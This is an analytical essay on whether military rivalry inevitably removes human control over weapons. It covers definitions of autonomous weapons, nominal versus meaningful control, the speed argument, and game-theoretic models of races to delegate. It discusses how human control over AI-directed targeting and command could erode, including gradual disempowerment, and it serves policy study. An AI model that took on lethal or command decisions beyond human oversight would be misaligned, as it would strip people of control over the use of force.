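# Does military competition inevitably remove human control over weapons?

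## What human control over a weapon means, and what the claim says

Human control over weapons is the power of people to decide when, where and against whom an armed force uses violence. Machines have had a growing part in those decisions since the 1940s. Their part is largest in an autonomous weapon system, which, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Governments have discussed such weapons in Geneva since 2014. In November 2026, as Anews reported, they gave their experts two more years without settling whether any new rules will be binding. People also disagree about whether rules could matter at all. Many soldiers, strategists and AI researchers expect rivalry between armed forces to push people out of the use of force, because they think the side that waits for a human decision will be slower and will lose. Whether they are right depends a good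 deal on what "control" means and how strong their claim is.

### The steps of an attack

Suppose an army wants to destroy a tank behind a ridge. It has to find the tank, identify it as an enemy tank (and not a tractor, a wreck or one of its own), decide to attack it, fire, and assess whether the shot worked. Soldiers call the steps up to the strike the "kill chain". Robert Work (2021), in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, lists the functions in this chain that the US military has handed to machines: acquiring and tracking possible targets, pointing them out to operators, ranking them, timing the shot, and steering the munition at the end of its flight.

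In the tank example, a drone's camera sweeps the ground while software marks and tracks anything that looks like a vehicle. The software identifies the object by comparing its features with a stored library of approved targets. The older American systems that Work describes do not attack if there is no match. A machine can also time the launch, guide the missile to the target, and compare pictures from before and after the strike.

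Deciding whether to attack requires more than matching an object to a target library. A family may live in the farmhouse beside the tank. International humanitarian law requires the attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions, and a match does not establish that an attack would meet any of these requirements. A machine can rank possible targets and propose one to an officer. If its designers and commanders allow it, the machine can also fire on a match without asking an officer. In that case, nobody has considered the risk to civilians unless someone did so before launch, when choosing the area and time of the attack.

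Three phrases describe a person's role in a weapon's attacks. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the weapon attacks by itself and nobody can intervene in time.

No definition of an autonomous weapon has international agreement. A widely used one, from the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), covers any weapon system that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only what an operator has selected. According to Work, the difference is one of order, since a person selects the target before activating a semi-autonomous weapon, whereas an autonomous weapon selects the target after a person activates it. The 2012 version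 of the directive said "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that "human" had been dropped, but the meaning stayed the same because the department defines an operator as a person. A new version may follow, as President Trump has ordered an update, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

The American categories don't exactly match the loop phrases. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, a briefing for members of Congress, equates autonomous weapons with "human out of the loop". But the Defense Department also counts a weapon as autonomous if an operator supervises it and can override it, which is "human on the loop". A reader therefore can't tell from the word "autonomous" alone whether anyone can still stop the attack.

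The primer's pairing of "semi-autonomous" with "in the loop" is loose too. The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select a whole group, such as one particular formation of tanks, and let the weapon choose among them, though a general class of target, such as a model of tank, is too broad to qualify. Just Security's July 2026 article *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a formation reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. The department's definition doesn't make clear whether the drones may then hunt for them one by one, and the swarm may have crossed from semi-autonomous to autonomous in mid-flight without any change to its software.

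None of this needs artificial intelligence. Once an aircraft had dropped it, the American "Fido" torpedo of 1943 homed in on a submarine by itself, using underwater microphones. A person had still picked the submarine, whereas a person laying a mine picks only the place and the time, and the target is whoever or whatever sets it off. A mine fits the plain wording of the definition of an autonomous weapon, and the Department of Defense excludes mines only by listing them as an exception. Bareis and Bächle, in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, observe that anti-personnel landmines have not faced the same demand for explicit human oversight, although they can do as much harm.

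Mines also show that people can control a weapon's effects without being able to stop it. Work's example is CAPTOR, an American deep-water mine of 1979 that released a torpedo when its sonar detected a hostile submarine. No civilian objects lay at that depth, the mine ignored surface ships, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were. The people who laid it therefore had a fair idea of what it could hit, even though nobody approved the shot. They could not have predicted this as well if the same mechanism had been set to attack surface ships in a busy strait. Checking only whether a person approved the shot would miss this difference.

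### Three places to lose control

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control more broadly, as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Control requires a working cycle of sensing, deciding and intervening, and enough capacity, including reaction time, to deal with obstacles. The paper adds that control exists at several levels, and that losing it at a lower level need not mean losing it higher up. A captain who lets the ship's guns fire automatically at incoming missiles has given up a low-level decision, but still chooses whether to switch the guns to that setting, and the government still chooses whether to send the ship.

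Human control can be lost, first, in the weapon's design. If the builders leave out the radio link or the approval step, no one can refuse an attack after launch. Most definitions try to capture this loss. A weapon's design doesn't always show whether a person will approve each attack, even though this loss seems the easiest to check because one could in principle take the weapon apart. Just Security describes the Altius drone, which its American maker, Anduril, has marketed as having an operator "on the loop". Anduril's chief executive nevertheless said in 2023 that an operator must make the final decision on whether to attack. If so, a drone that can run the whole sequence by itself has a human in the loop because its users choose to put one there, and they could choose otherwise without buying a new drone.

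Human control can also be lost in practice while the approval step remains. Control is nominal when a person formally approves attacks but lacks the time, information or authority to refuse them. Suppose a targeting system proposes eighty strikes in an hour and one officer must approve each. She has forty-five seconds per strike, which is enough to see that a file is complete but hardly enough to find out whether it describes the right house. She is in the loop by any definition. In the terms of Chin and colleagues, she can intervene, but the system does the sensing and most of the deciding.

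Treaty negotiators use the phrase "meaningful human control" for what such an officer lacks, which is control that is real and not merely formal. The British group Article 36 introduced the phrase in 2013, and Sauer (2016), in *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’*, contrasts it with the "mindless pushing of a button" in response to whatever the machine puts forward. On Sauer's account, an operator needs enough information about the target, enough control over the weapon, the ability to assess its effects, and time to think. States have not agreed on a definition, so it remains unsettled how much information or time is enough. Bareis and Bächle argue that people use the terms "meaningful human control" and "autonomous" to press a view of how things ought to be, not as neutral descriptions. Someone who reports that meaningful control has disappeared is partly stating a fact and partly judging how much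 control is enough, so two honest observers of the same officer could disagree.

The US government avoids the phrase and uses a different standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not require a human in the loop. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that a person can meet this standard by assessing the surroundings and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates autonomously.

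The third place is command. Here software draws up the plan, and people carry it out. Every soldier may aim and fire in person, so that no autonomous weapon is present at all, while a machine has chosen which village to attack, in what order and with what. Just Security points to what the company Scale AI calls "agentic warfare", in which AI systems plan multi-step actions and put courses of action to commanders, and finds it unclear where this would fall under the American definitions, which concern weapons. Official thinking has moved in this direction. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, describes revised US targeting doctrine that looks ahead from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". (A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the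 loop for critical operational decisions.)

Loss of control in command is the reverse of the captain's case, because people still fire the weapons but no longer decide what they are used for. Requiring an approval button on every weapon would not prevent this, and would do little for the officer with forty-five seconds.

### Three versions of the claim

The inevitability claim is that competition between armed forces will remove human control whatever states decide. People who argue about it shift between three versions, and an observation that would refute one may not affect another.

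In its strongest version, the claim is that human control must eventually disappear in any competitive system. Delegation, meaning the handing of a decision in the use of force from a person to a machine, gives an advantage, so a force that refuses it either loses or copies the winner. On this view, no refusal can last, and treaties and good intentions affect only when control is lost.

The strongest version of the claim allows no exceptions, so a single one would disprove it. The exception would have to be armed forces in a serious and lasting rivalry that could build the weapon and had something to gain from it in battle, but still kept people in control. A case wouldn't count if the weapon didn't work or if the human control was only nominal. A defender can always reply that removal hasn't happened yet, and no observation could count against that reply. To be testable, the claim therefore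 has to specify a period within which the restrained side should have lost or given in. The claim would also fail if people in the kill chain made a force fight better, for example by stopping weapons from destroying their own side's troops, because competition would then keep them there.

In the second version of the claim, competition makes the removal of human control likely unless something stops it. Officials usually put the claim this way. Robert Work, while still US deputy defense secretary, said in March 2016 that the United States would not delegate lethal authority to a machine, except in things faster than human reaction, such as cyber or electronic warfare. He added that a competitor might be more willing to delegate, and that Washington would then have to decide how best to compete. The 2026 targeting doctrine is also conditional, stating that the speed of war and adversaries'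 progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". Sauer, who wants a ban, comes close to this position. He warns that one leading country's decision to field such weapons would prompt others to follow, but says delegation "will not inexorably happen" if states find the political will to prevent it.

One case of restraint cannot refute a claim about likelihood, but a pattern would count against it. Competition would not be what drives delegation if armed forces facing dangerous rivals delegated no more than those facing none, after allowing for differences in money and technical skill, or if delegation tracked another factor, such as a shortage of recruits. The weak point in this version of the claim is the word "something". Its defenders need to name in advance what could hold delegation back (a treaty, a domestic law, fear of accidents, officers who distrust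 the machine), because otherwise they can explain away every case of restraint after the fact.

On the third version, control disappears through a series of small steps, each taken for a sensible reason, without any minister or general deciding to remove it. Kulveit and colleagues made a similar argument about civilisation as a whole in 2025. As Chin and colleagues summarise it, the economy, culture and states could each follow their own incentives away from human preferences, until people can no longer meaningfully influence outcomes. With weapons, the drift might begin with software that tracks targets. A few years later, the software also ranks them. Then, because the operators nearly always agree with the ranking, somebody changes the default so that an attack goes ahead unless a person objects.

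The third version is the hardest to check because it requires no single moment of defeat or decision. It would be wrong if records showed that someone with authority had considered the sum of the steps and approved it, since that would be a choice rather than a drift. It would also be weakened if armed forces regularly reversed such steps, or if people who gave up control over one step of the kill chain gained as much control over another. Checking this would require following the same task in the same force over years, and measuring how long operators spend on each proposal and how often they refuse. Even then, the numbers would need careful interpretation, because a refusal rate falling towards zero would fit the third version but could also mean that the machine's proposals had improved.

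## The argument from speed, numbers and broken communications

The main argument for the inevitability claim was published two decades before today's AI. Thomas K. Adams, a retired US Army lieutenant colonel, predicted in *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking* (2001) that coming weapons would be too fast, small and numerous for people to direct, and would make the battlefield too complex as well. The paper appeared in the journal of the Army War College.

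Adams traced the loss of control more to automated information systems than to the weapons themselves. Sensors collect more data than a headquarters can read, so software sorts it, and a commander who sees only what the software passes on has already handed over part of the decision. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the US armed services, insisted that technology could equip the warrior but never replace him. Adams answered that computers had not begun to approach their theoretical limits. According to an *Aviation Week* report that I. M. Esperto (2001) copied to a pilots' forum, Adams thought the difference between machines that help make attack decisions and machines that make them alone was "a matter of programming". The Altius drone, whose approval step is optional, fits that description.

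The timetable of the period has proved less accurate. In 2000 the Senate Armed Services Committee set goals for a third of deep-strike aircraft to be uncrewed within ten years and a third of ground combat vehicles within fifteen. Adams saw this as a long step towards the future he described, but the US armed forces met neither goal. This is weak evidence about control, though, because an uncrewed aircraft may still have a pilot on the ground who approves every shot.

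### Algorithmic warfare and hyperwar

Robert Work brought similar ideas into Pentagon planning. In *20YY*, published in January 2014, he and Shawn Brimley forecast that increasingly autonomous systems would soon replace remotely piloted ones on land, at sea, in the air and in space, and that the United States "will be driven to these systems". Work's later article, *Algorithmic Warfare And Human-Machine Collaborative Battle Networks*, describes machines teaming with other machines as well as with people. Work called this "algorithmic warfare". He expected it to grow out of existing networks of sensors and guided weapons, and thought it would be revolutionary only if those networks came to operate much better than before.

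John Allen, a retired Marine general, and the AI entrepreneur Amir Husain went further in 2017 with the word "hyperwar". *Automation and the Future of Command and Control* recounts that in a hyperwar, human decision-making may be almost entirely absent from the "OODA loop". This is the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting that the American fighter pilot John Boyd used to describe how opponents in combat respond to each other. If machines run the whole cycle, a side that stops to ask a person will be deciding about a situation that has already changed.

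Some Chinese military writers expect the same thing. The American analyst Elsa Kania took the title of her 2017 report, *Battlefield Singularity*, from their idea of a point beyond which human minds can no longer keep pace with combat. The agreement between American and Chinese officers shows how widely soldiers believe the argument, and their beliefs affect what armed forces buy. It is weaker evidence that the argument is correct, because strategists in the two countries read each other's work.

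The claim applies to generals as well as gunners. Common Dreams' *Robot Generals* (2020) reports that US strategists consider machines increasingly essential at senior command levels, because sensor data is multiplying and battles that once took days or weeks could take hours or even minutes. War Room (September 2026), an Army War College publication, rejected the popular compromise in which people work alongside AI. It conceded that this will probably work in some kinds of operation, but held that it "will almost certainly not work" in high-intensity war. It compared the problem to the *I Love Lucy* episode in which Lucy and Ethel wrap chocolates from a factory conveyor belt, which speeds up until they are hiding the ones they can't wrap in their hats and mouths. An officer facing a queue of strike proposals could keep up by approving them all.

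### Machines that command soldiers

Most of these forecasts predict that machines will replace the people who fight, but Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, expect machines to replace the people who give the orders. They argue against Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst who proposed the centaur, with its human head and horse's body, as the model for future forces. In a centaur team, people supply judgment while machines supply speed, sensors and strength. Sparrow and Henschke instead use the minotaur, with its bull's head and human body, as their model, because they think AI will direct human soldiers in many kinds of fighting.

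Sparrow and Henschke's reason is that AI has advanced faster than robotics. Software can already merge feeds from drones, satellites and helmet cameras to identify enemy forces in near real time, which a human staff can't always do. Robots still struggle with mud, snow, forests and stairs. Clearing a building, placing explosives or servicing a ship's engine needs hands, but software may be able to choose the ship's route and rank its targets without a person. They argue that drones have hidden this difference, because the air has few obstacles and nothing to pick up. They see an existing example of the minotaur, a human team directed by AI, in Amazon's warehouses, where software tells workers what to fetch and from which shelf, and the workers couldn't find the goods without it.

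The warehouse example shows that such teams are practical, though nobody in a warehouse is trying to deceive the software. Sparrow and Henschke also argue that as operations speed up, moving some battlefield command to AI will prevent friendly fire and keep more soldiers alive, so there will often be an ethical duty to do it. An army that cared about its troops would have this moral reason even against a weak enemy with no AI. If such armies hand over command, competition between equals isn't the whole cause.

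The worry about command reappeared in 2026 in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026). The paper lists "gradual disempowerment", Kulveit and colleagues' term for a slow loss of human influence across society, among the dangers of military AI. It also describes the American programme to connect the sensors and forces of all the services, whose three stages are "sense", "make sense" and "act". AI is central to the second stage, where it organises and analyses incoming information for the commander with increasing speed and autonomy. The commander keeps the authority to decide, but what she decides about is increasingly the product of software, as Adams expected. Fujimoto and Benz present this as a risk that arms control could address, so their account does not support the strongest claim of inevitability.

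### The argument in four premises

Put together, these texts supply an argument that runs as follows:

1. Delegation gives an advantage. A force that lets machines decide reacts sooner, directs more weapons at once and keeps fighting when the enemy cuts its communications.
2. The advantage decides wars. Better training, more money or a sounder strategy cannot make up for lacking it.
3. Rivals will take the advantage.
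4. Nobody can afford to abstain, because a state that keeps people in control will lose to one that does not.

The conclusion is the inevitability claim in its strongest version.

Even if every premise is true, the premises give states a reason to delegate only the decisions that machines handle better. All human control would end only if that advantage extended to every decision, including whether to fight at all. Armed forces might instead hand over only the last seconds of missile defence.

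### Eighty-three seconds

A ship's radar cannot detect a missile skimming the waves until it comes over the horizon. If the radar is 15 metres above the water and the missile is at 5 metres, that happens when the missile is about 25 kilometres away. At 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, the missile reaches the ship 83 seconds later.

The crew cannot spend all of that time deciding. If the ship's interceptor averages 600 metres per second, it needs about 3 seconds to travel 2 kilometres. It has to hit the missile at least that far out to keep debris off the ship, and the missile passes that point after 77 seconds, so the interceptor must leave by the 73rd second. If the radar takes 10 seconds to establish a reliable track and the launcher takes 5 to fire, a person has 58 seconds to decide. That is enough time for an alert officer who needs 20 seconds to check the track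 against friendly aircraft and approve the shot.

She can't if the missile flies three times as fast. At 900 metres per second it arrives in 28 seconds, and the same subtractions leave her 7. Numbers have much the same effect. If eight of the slower missiles appear together and she must approve each shot in turn, she has about 7 seconds for each. She could approve fire against all eight at once and get her 58 seconds back, but she would then be less likely to notice if one of the eight were a friendly helicopter.

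All these figures are assumptions, and even in the easiest case she would lose the minute if the crew were sleepy or the radar contact came late. They still show that whether an attack is too fast for people depends on the missile, the number of missiles and the kind of approval. Armed forces also have reasons to use some of the available time for human approval. C-RAM, an American gun system, can shoot down incoming rockets and mortar shells without human supervision. Sparrow and Henschke, citing Scharre, report that US doctrine nevertheless requires a person to authorise each engagement, to reduce the risk of hitting American forces. Scharre adds that similar systems keep a human only on the loop, and he suggests that faster combat may make this more common and even necessary.

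In a planned strike, the attacker does not have to act before an enemy missile arrives. Suppose an army wants to destroy an ammunition depot 200 kilometres away. The staff spends six hours confirming what the building is and planning the attack, an officer takes ten minutes to approve it, and a missile flying at 300 metres per second takes eleven minutes to arrive. Cutting out the officer shortens the operation from 381 minutes to 371, which gains the army nothing because the depot will be there in either case.

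If a rocket launcher drives away fifteen minutes after firing and a missile takes eleven minutes to reach it, four minutes remain to find the launcher, identify it and approve the strike. The army could save time by removing the officer who approves the strike. It could also keep an armed drone overhead whose missile lands in thirty seconds, which would leave more than the ten minutes the officer needs. Removing a person helps only if that person's step makes the attack late, and an army can often shorten another step instead.

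Large numbers of planned strikes create a different pressure. Approving a thousand strikes a day at ten minutes each takes 167 hours of work, or about twenty-one officers on eight-hour shifts. A large army can supply that many, but it may well prefer to assign two and give them about a minute per file. Human control would then become nominal to save on staff, even though the enemy's speed did not require it.

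Extra time does not help if broken communications keep the request from reaching the officer. Scharre (2018), in *Autonomous Weapons*, gives only two reasons to take the person out of the loop, speed and the loss of contact with an uncrewed vehicle, and jamming over Ukraine has made lost contact an everyday problem. A weapon that loses contact can still strike a depot that an officer picked before launch. The army faces a choice only when the weapon is meant to find targets that nobody knew about at launch. It can then let the weapon select and attack targets on its own, call off the attack when contact fails, or send a crew.

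### Whether delegation is an advantage

Noel Sharkey, a British professor of AI and robotics, attacked the first premise by denying that machines can do the job. In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* ("evitable" means avoidable), Sharkey (2012) gave three reasons why a robot cannot distinguish civilians from combatants as the law requires. A robot's sensors may detect a human being but reveal little else about the person. No definition of a civilian is precise enough to program, since the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines a civilian only as someone who isn't a combatant. A robot also lacks the common sense to read a situation, which Sharkey suspected might be impossible to compute.

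Sharkey made a similar point about proportionality, the rule against civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military gain. Software can solve what he called the easy problem of choosing the bomb that does the least damage. In his example, choosing a better munition for a strike near a school might kill 50 of its 200 children instead of all of them. The hard problem is whether to strike near the school at all, and he held that only an accountable human commander can weigh that.

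Sharkey attributed part of the belief in capable robot soldiers to imprecise language. When roboticists call a machine "ethical" or "humane", listeners credit it with abilities that its program lacks. He compared such a robot to a thermostat that a court orders a cruel care-home owner to install. The thermostat keeps the residents warm, but the people who had it installed made the moral decision.

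Some of this has dated. Sharkey expected machines to manage limited visual discrimination, in narrow circumstances, within the next fifty years. Eleven years later, Sparrow and Henschke wrote that machines could increasingly identify enemy equipment and personnel. They also answer the legal objection for some battles. If every tank or submarine in an area is a lawful target, a machine only needs to tell tanks from tractors, or submarines from whales. That reply works in a desert or the deep ocean but not in a town, and it doesn't answer Sharkey's question about the school.

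Another problem is that Sharkey's argument shows why lawful armed forces should not delegate, while the premise is about what wins. His own example illustrates this: the Israeli Harpy circles until it detects a radar and then dives on it. It checks the signal against a database of friendly radars, but it can't tell whether the radar stands on an anti-aircraft post or on the roof of a school. Israel built it anyway, and it can still be useful to an air force that wants enemy radars switched off.

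In *Prediction and Judgment*, published in *International Security* in 2022, Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay argue that keeping people involved has military value. They treat AI as a technology that makes prediction easier. When one ingredient of a decision becomes easier to get, the ingredients used with it become more valuable, just as cheaper printers raise the demand for ink. Prediction is used with data and judgment, and by judgment they mean deciding what matters and how much.

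Deciding whether to strike requires both a prediction and a value judgment. Suppose *p* is the probability that a vehicle carries an enemy commander, *V* is the value of killing him and *C* is the harm of hitting the wrong people. Striking is worthwhile on average if *pV* exceeds (1 − *p*)*C*, which means *p* must exceed *C*/(*V* + *C*). Someone who thinks a mistake is nine times as bad as a success is good should strike only when *p* is above 90 per cent, while someone who weighs the two equally should strike when it is above 50 per cent. Better data will improve a machine's estimate of *p*, but no amount of data can determine *C*. Officers, lawyers and allied governments disagree about *C*, and it may change overnight if a strike kills a family.

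Goldfarb and Lindsay expect automation to work where data is good and the judgment is clear, so they do not say that people must approve everything. They expect trouble where armed forces automate without good data. Data in war is often bad, partly because the enemy works to corrupt it. They therefore predict that wars with AI will bring uncertainty, friction inside armed forces and continual controversy, and they doubt forecasts of quick robotic victories.

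A defender of the inevitability claim can accept nearly all of this and reply that the commander can exercise her judgment before the attack. She can set *C* in the morning and load the 90 per cent threshold into a hundred drones. Her judgment is then more valuable, because a mistake in it is repeated a hundred times, yet nobody approves the shots. This shows that valuable judgment does not guarantee a human in the loop. But it moves human control to an earlier stage, as with the deep-water minefield. Whether enough control remains depends on how much conditions can change between morning and the attack.

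### Whether speed decides wars

The second premise relies heavily on Boyd's loop, and James Johnson thinks its users have misread it. His 2022 article in *Defence Studies*, *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, returns to orientation, the step Boyd stressed most. In this step, people use experience, emotion and rules of thumb to make sense of what they observe. Johnson argues that machine learning cannot reliably do this in novel and uncertain conditions, and that spreading AI through the armed forces therefore makes people more important. US Marine Corps doctrine, quoted in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, likewise holds that a military decision "is not merely a mathematical computation".

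Faster decisions can make a force commit a mistake sooner. If an enemy parks fifty inflatable tanks in a field, a force that observes, decides and acts in two seconds, without questioning why the tanks are in the open, will use up its missiles within minutes. A slower force may recognize the decoys in time to save its missiles.

Johnson's objection is strongest for campaigns and weakest for the ship. A crew needs little orientation to interpret an object approaching at 300 metres per second just above the waves, and stopping to reflect may get them killed. Defenders of the argument from speed can also reply that, in a campaign, an enemy moving fast enough can deny a slower side the time to orient. That reply assumes that the faster side understands its own situation. If both sides use machines that interpret the battlefield poorly, speed favours whichever side happens to misread it less.

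Earlier forecasts that humans would become irrelevant in combat give some reason for caution. Herr (2015), in *Will Humans Matter in the Wars of 2030?*, recalls that analysts in the 1960s also expected human performance to matter much less in future combat. American fighters of that period relied on guided missiles, and the F-4 Phantom entered service without a built-in gun. Over Vietnam the missiles often missed, and in 1969 the US Navy founded the Topgun school to teach its crews to dogfight again. According to an article in War on the Rocks, firearms, steamships and tanks changed what combatants did without replacing them, and human judgment will always be necessary in combat.

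The precedent is weaker than it looks. *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged* covers much the same history, from the stirrup to the atomic bomb, and points out that people remained the sole decision-makers throughout. Tanks replaced horses, but advanced AI might replace the officer who decides where the tanks go, and earlier changes in equipment can't show whether it will. The missiles of the 1960s are a closer parallel because they took over part of a pilot's skill, but they failed for technical reasons that engineers later did much to fix. The history is therefore a reason to doubt confident predictions about dates, but it gives little support to the word "always" in War on the Rocks.

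Winning engagements may also not be enough to win the war. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025) contrasts predictions of "post-human warfare" with fear, honor and interest, the motives Thucydides has Athenian envoys give for keeping their empire. The paper does not call better unmanned weapons futile, but if people fight from those motives, a side that loses every exchange of drones in the first week may refuse to give in. The outcome then depends on factories, allies and willingness to suffer. The second premise holds only if the early advantage is so large that the loser has no chance to recover. A surprise attack that destroys an air force on the ground might give such an advantage, but a small gain in reaction time over a war of several years probably would not.

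### Whether anyone can abstain

The third premise, that rivals will take the advantage, has the most evidence. Sharkey, while calling for a ban, wrote that the plans of all the US forces showed a clear intention to use autonomous robots and that China, Russia, Israel and Britain were following. *Agentic warfare and the role of the human*, by the Canadian disarmament group Project Ploughshares, describes little trust between Washington and Beijing and no binding agreement between them on military AI. Neither Sharkey nor Project Ploughshares expects restraint to come about on its own. But plans don't show that the weapons are in service, and a rival that builds a machine able to attack alone may still keep a person in the loop, as the US Army does with C-RAM. Each side's choice also depends on its guess about the other, which is a problem for game theory.

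The fourth premise is that nations must give up human control because keeping it puts them at a disadvantage. *Moths to the Flame* puts this about as strongly as anyone, asserting that all nations "have no choice" but to depend more and more on smarter and faster weapons. As evidence, it describes how aircraft lead to anti-aircraft missiles, which lead to missiles that destroy those missiles, then to jammers and decoys, and then to smarter missiles. This shows that armed forces respond to each other's technology, but not that each response must remove human control. Decoys are arguably a reason to restore it.

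Scharre weighs the disadvantage of forgoing autonomous weapons alongside the questions of whether they are legal, ethical and safe. Without the technology, a ship facing eight missiles could be lost, while a strike on the depot would take ten minutes longer, with no military consequence. A government could reasonably accept the delay but not the loss of the ship. It would then have automatic missile defence and human approval of planned strikes, a policy that the word "abstain" doesn't describe well. The defenders' best answer is that as missiles get faster and drones more numerous, more decisions come to resemble the ship's, so a government that draws the line today may have to redraw it in five years.

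Rivals can also agree to shared limits, which would reduce the military disadvantage of keeping human control. Sharkey wants a prohibition on autonomous lethal targeting, and Project Ploughshares calls agentic warfare a choice that law and policy can constrain. Fujimoto and Benz cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty as a precedent, since Washington and Moscow both limited defences that they had military reasons to want. They admit that the precedent is imperfect. Inspectors could tell one Soviet missile from another by measuring its neutrons, but no comparable measurement reveals what an AI system will do. If neither side can verify the other's promise, both still have the fear that the fourth premise describes.

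Fear of falling behind can do damage even when it is unfounded. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from DKI APCSS, a US Defense Department institute in Hawaii, observes that American thinking increasingly presents speed as necessary for survival and hesitation as a possible liability. It considers much of the ethical anxiety about military AI misplaced, yet it warns that armed forces rushing to keep pace may field systems before testing them enough to fully understand their limits. A force that skips the tests may replace officers with a machine that fights worse, and learn this only in battle.

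## Game-theoretic models of a race to delegate

In a military rivalry, one side's fearful guess about the other can bring about what both sides fear. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, which *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) defines as a situation where the steps a state takes to make itself safer trigger countermeasures that leave everyone worse off. Suppose a state lets its drones attack without human approval, only so that enemy jamming can't ground them. Its neighbour sees the drones but doesn't know the motive, so it does the same.

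How badly a race to delegate ends depends on what each side stands to gain. In the worst case, the two states are in a prisoner's dilemma. In the original story, police question two men separately, and each will get a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does. Both confess and serve longer than if they had both kept quiet. The premise that nobody can safely abstain from delegation amounts to the claim that armed forces are in the same position.

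### A worked example

Two equally strong states each choose whether to Keep human approval of attacks or to Delegate. The payoffs below are invented for illustration. The letter *c* stands for the harm a state does to itself by delegating, through accidents and unwanted escalation.

| | Rival Keeps | Rival Delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **State Keeps** | 3 | −1 |
| **State Delegates** | 4 − *c* | 1 − *c* |

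If only one side delegates, it starts with a payoff of 4, compared with 3 for each side when both keep human control, because its weapons don't depend on operators or on communication links that can be jammed. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) also describes this advantage. The side that keeps human control faces that advantage and gets −1. If both delegate, their advantages cancel out and each gets 1, minus the losses from its own accidents.

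Suppose *c* is 0.5. Against a Keeper, delegating yields 3.5 and keeping yields 3. Against a Delegator, delegating yields 0.5 and keeping yields −1. Delegating is better in both cases, so both states delegate and get 0.5 each, although they would get 3 each if both kept control. The same holds whenever *c* is below 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the inevitability claim is right in this case, at least if the states choose only once.

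If *c* is 1.5, a state facing a Keeper gets 3 by keeping and 2.5 by delegating. Facing a Delegator, it gets −1 by keeping and −0.5 by delegating. For any *c* between 1 and 2, each state does best by matching the other, so mutual keeping and mutual delegation are both stable. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) calls this kind of game a trust dilemma and argues that it describes a race to build superintelligent AI better than the prisoner's dilemma does, because the race is so dangerous. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also uses game theory to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Neither paper is about weapons.

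If a state thinks its rival will keep human control with probability *q*, keeping control has an expected payoff of 4*q* − 1 and delegating has one of 3*q* + 1 − *c*. Keeping control is therefore better when *q* exceeds 2 − *c*. That threshold is 90 per cent when *c* is 1.1, 50 per cent when *c* is 1.5 and 10 per cent when *c* is 1.9.

When *c* is above 2, a state does better by keeping human control, whatever its rival does. If *c* is 2.5, for example, a state whose rival delegates loses 1 by keeping control and 1.5 by delegating. It would therefore keep human control out of self-interest, without a treaty.

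The same arithmetic applies to many states. Suppose a hundred of them meet in pairs, and each occasionally copies whichever policy has had the higher average payoff. Keeping spreads when the share of Keepers exceeds 2 − *c*, which is one half at *c* = 1.5. If 60 of the hundred keep, Keepers average 1.4 and Delegators 1.3, so the Delegators gradually switch. If only 40 keep, the averages are 0.6 and 0.7, and human approval dies out. The two cases involve identical weapons and differ only in the starting share of Keepers. Raising *c* to 1.7 would lower the threshold to 30 per cent, so keeping would spread in the second case too.

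Whether delegation is inevitable in this game therefore depends on *c*, which armed forces can estimate, for instance from their accident records, and which people can change. A law that held commanders responsible for their machines' mistakes would raise *c*, while making the weapons more reliable would lower it and could push states from mutual restraint into the prisoner's dilemma.

### Published models of AI races

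Most published race models are about companies or states trying to build powerful AI first, so applying them to weapons takes some care. In the best known, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), *n* teams compete. Each team draws a capability at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's chosen safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to everybody. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each loser, where *e* measures enmity, so at *e* = 1 losing the race is as bad as a disaster.

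Armstrong and colleagues look for the equilibrium, the set of choices where no team gains by changing its choice alone. If nobody knows any team's capability, even their own, the risk of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero once *μ* reaches *en*. With *μ* at 1 and full enmity, the risk is 50 per cent for two teams and 80 per cent for five. Halving the enmity between two teams eliminates the risk. By the model's formulas, the risk for two fully hostile teams rises to 67 per cent if they learn their own capabilities, or everyone's. When capabilities are public, a leader with a close rival cuts safety to stay in front.

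Teams can choose complete safety even in a race with one prize, if skill matters enough compared with cutting corners. An army usually loses less by coming second in a race to field weapons, because it still gets its autonomous drones, even if a year late. The exception would be if that year's lead gave its rival an advantage large enough to win a war before the drones arrived.

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) replaces teams that calculate their best choice with a population that copies success, as in the example of the hundred states. Unsafe teams work *s* times as fast as safe ones but run a risk *r* of losing everything. When the prize is close and much larger than everyday earnings, the model reduces to comparing each team's share of the prize. If the average prize per round is 1, two safe teams get ½ each, while a safe team that meets an unsafe one gets nothing.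 An unsafe team gets (1 − *r*)*s* against a safe one and half of that against another unsafe one.

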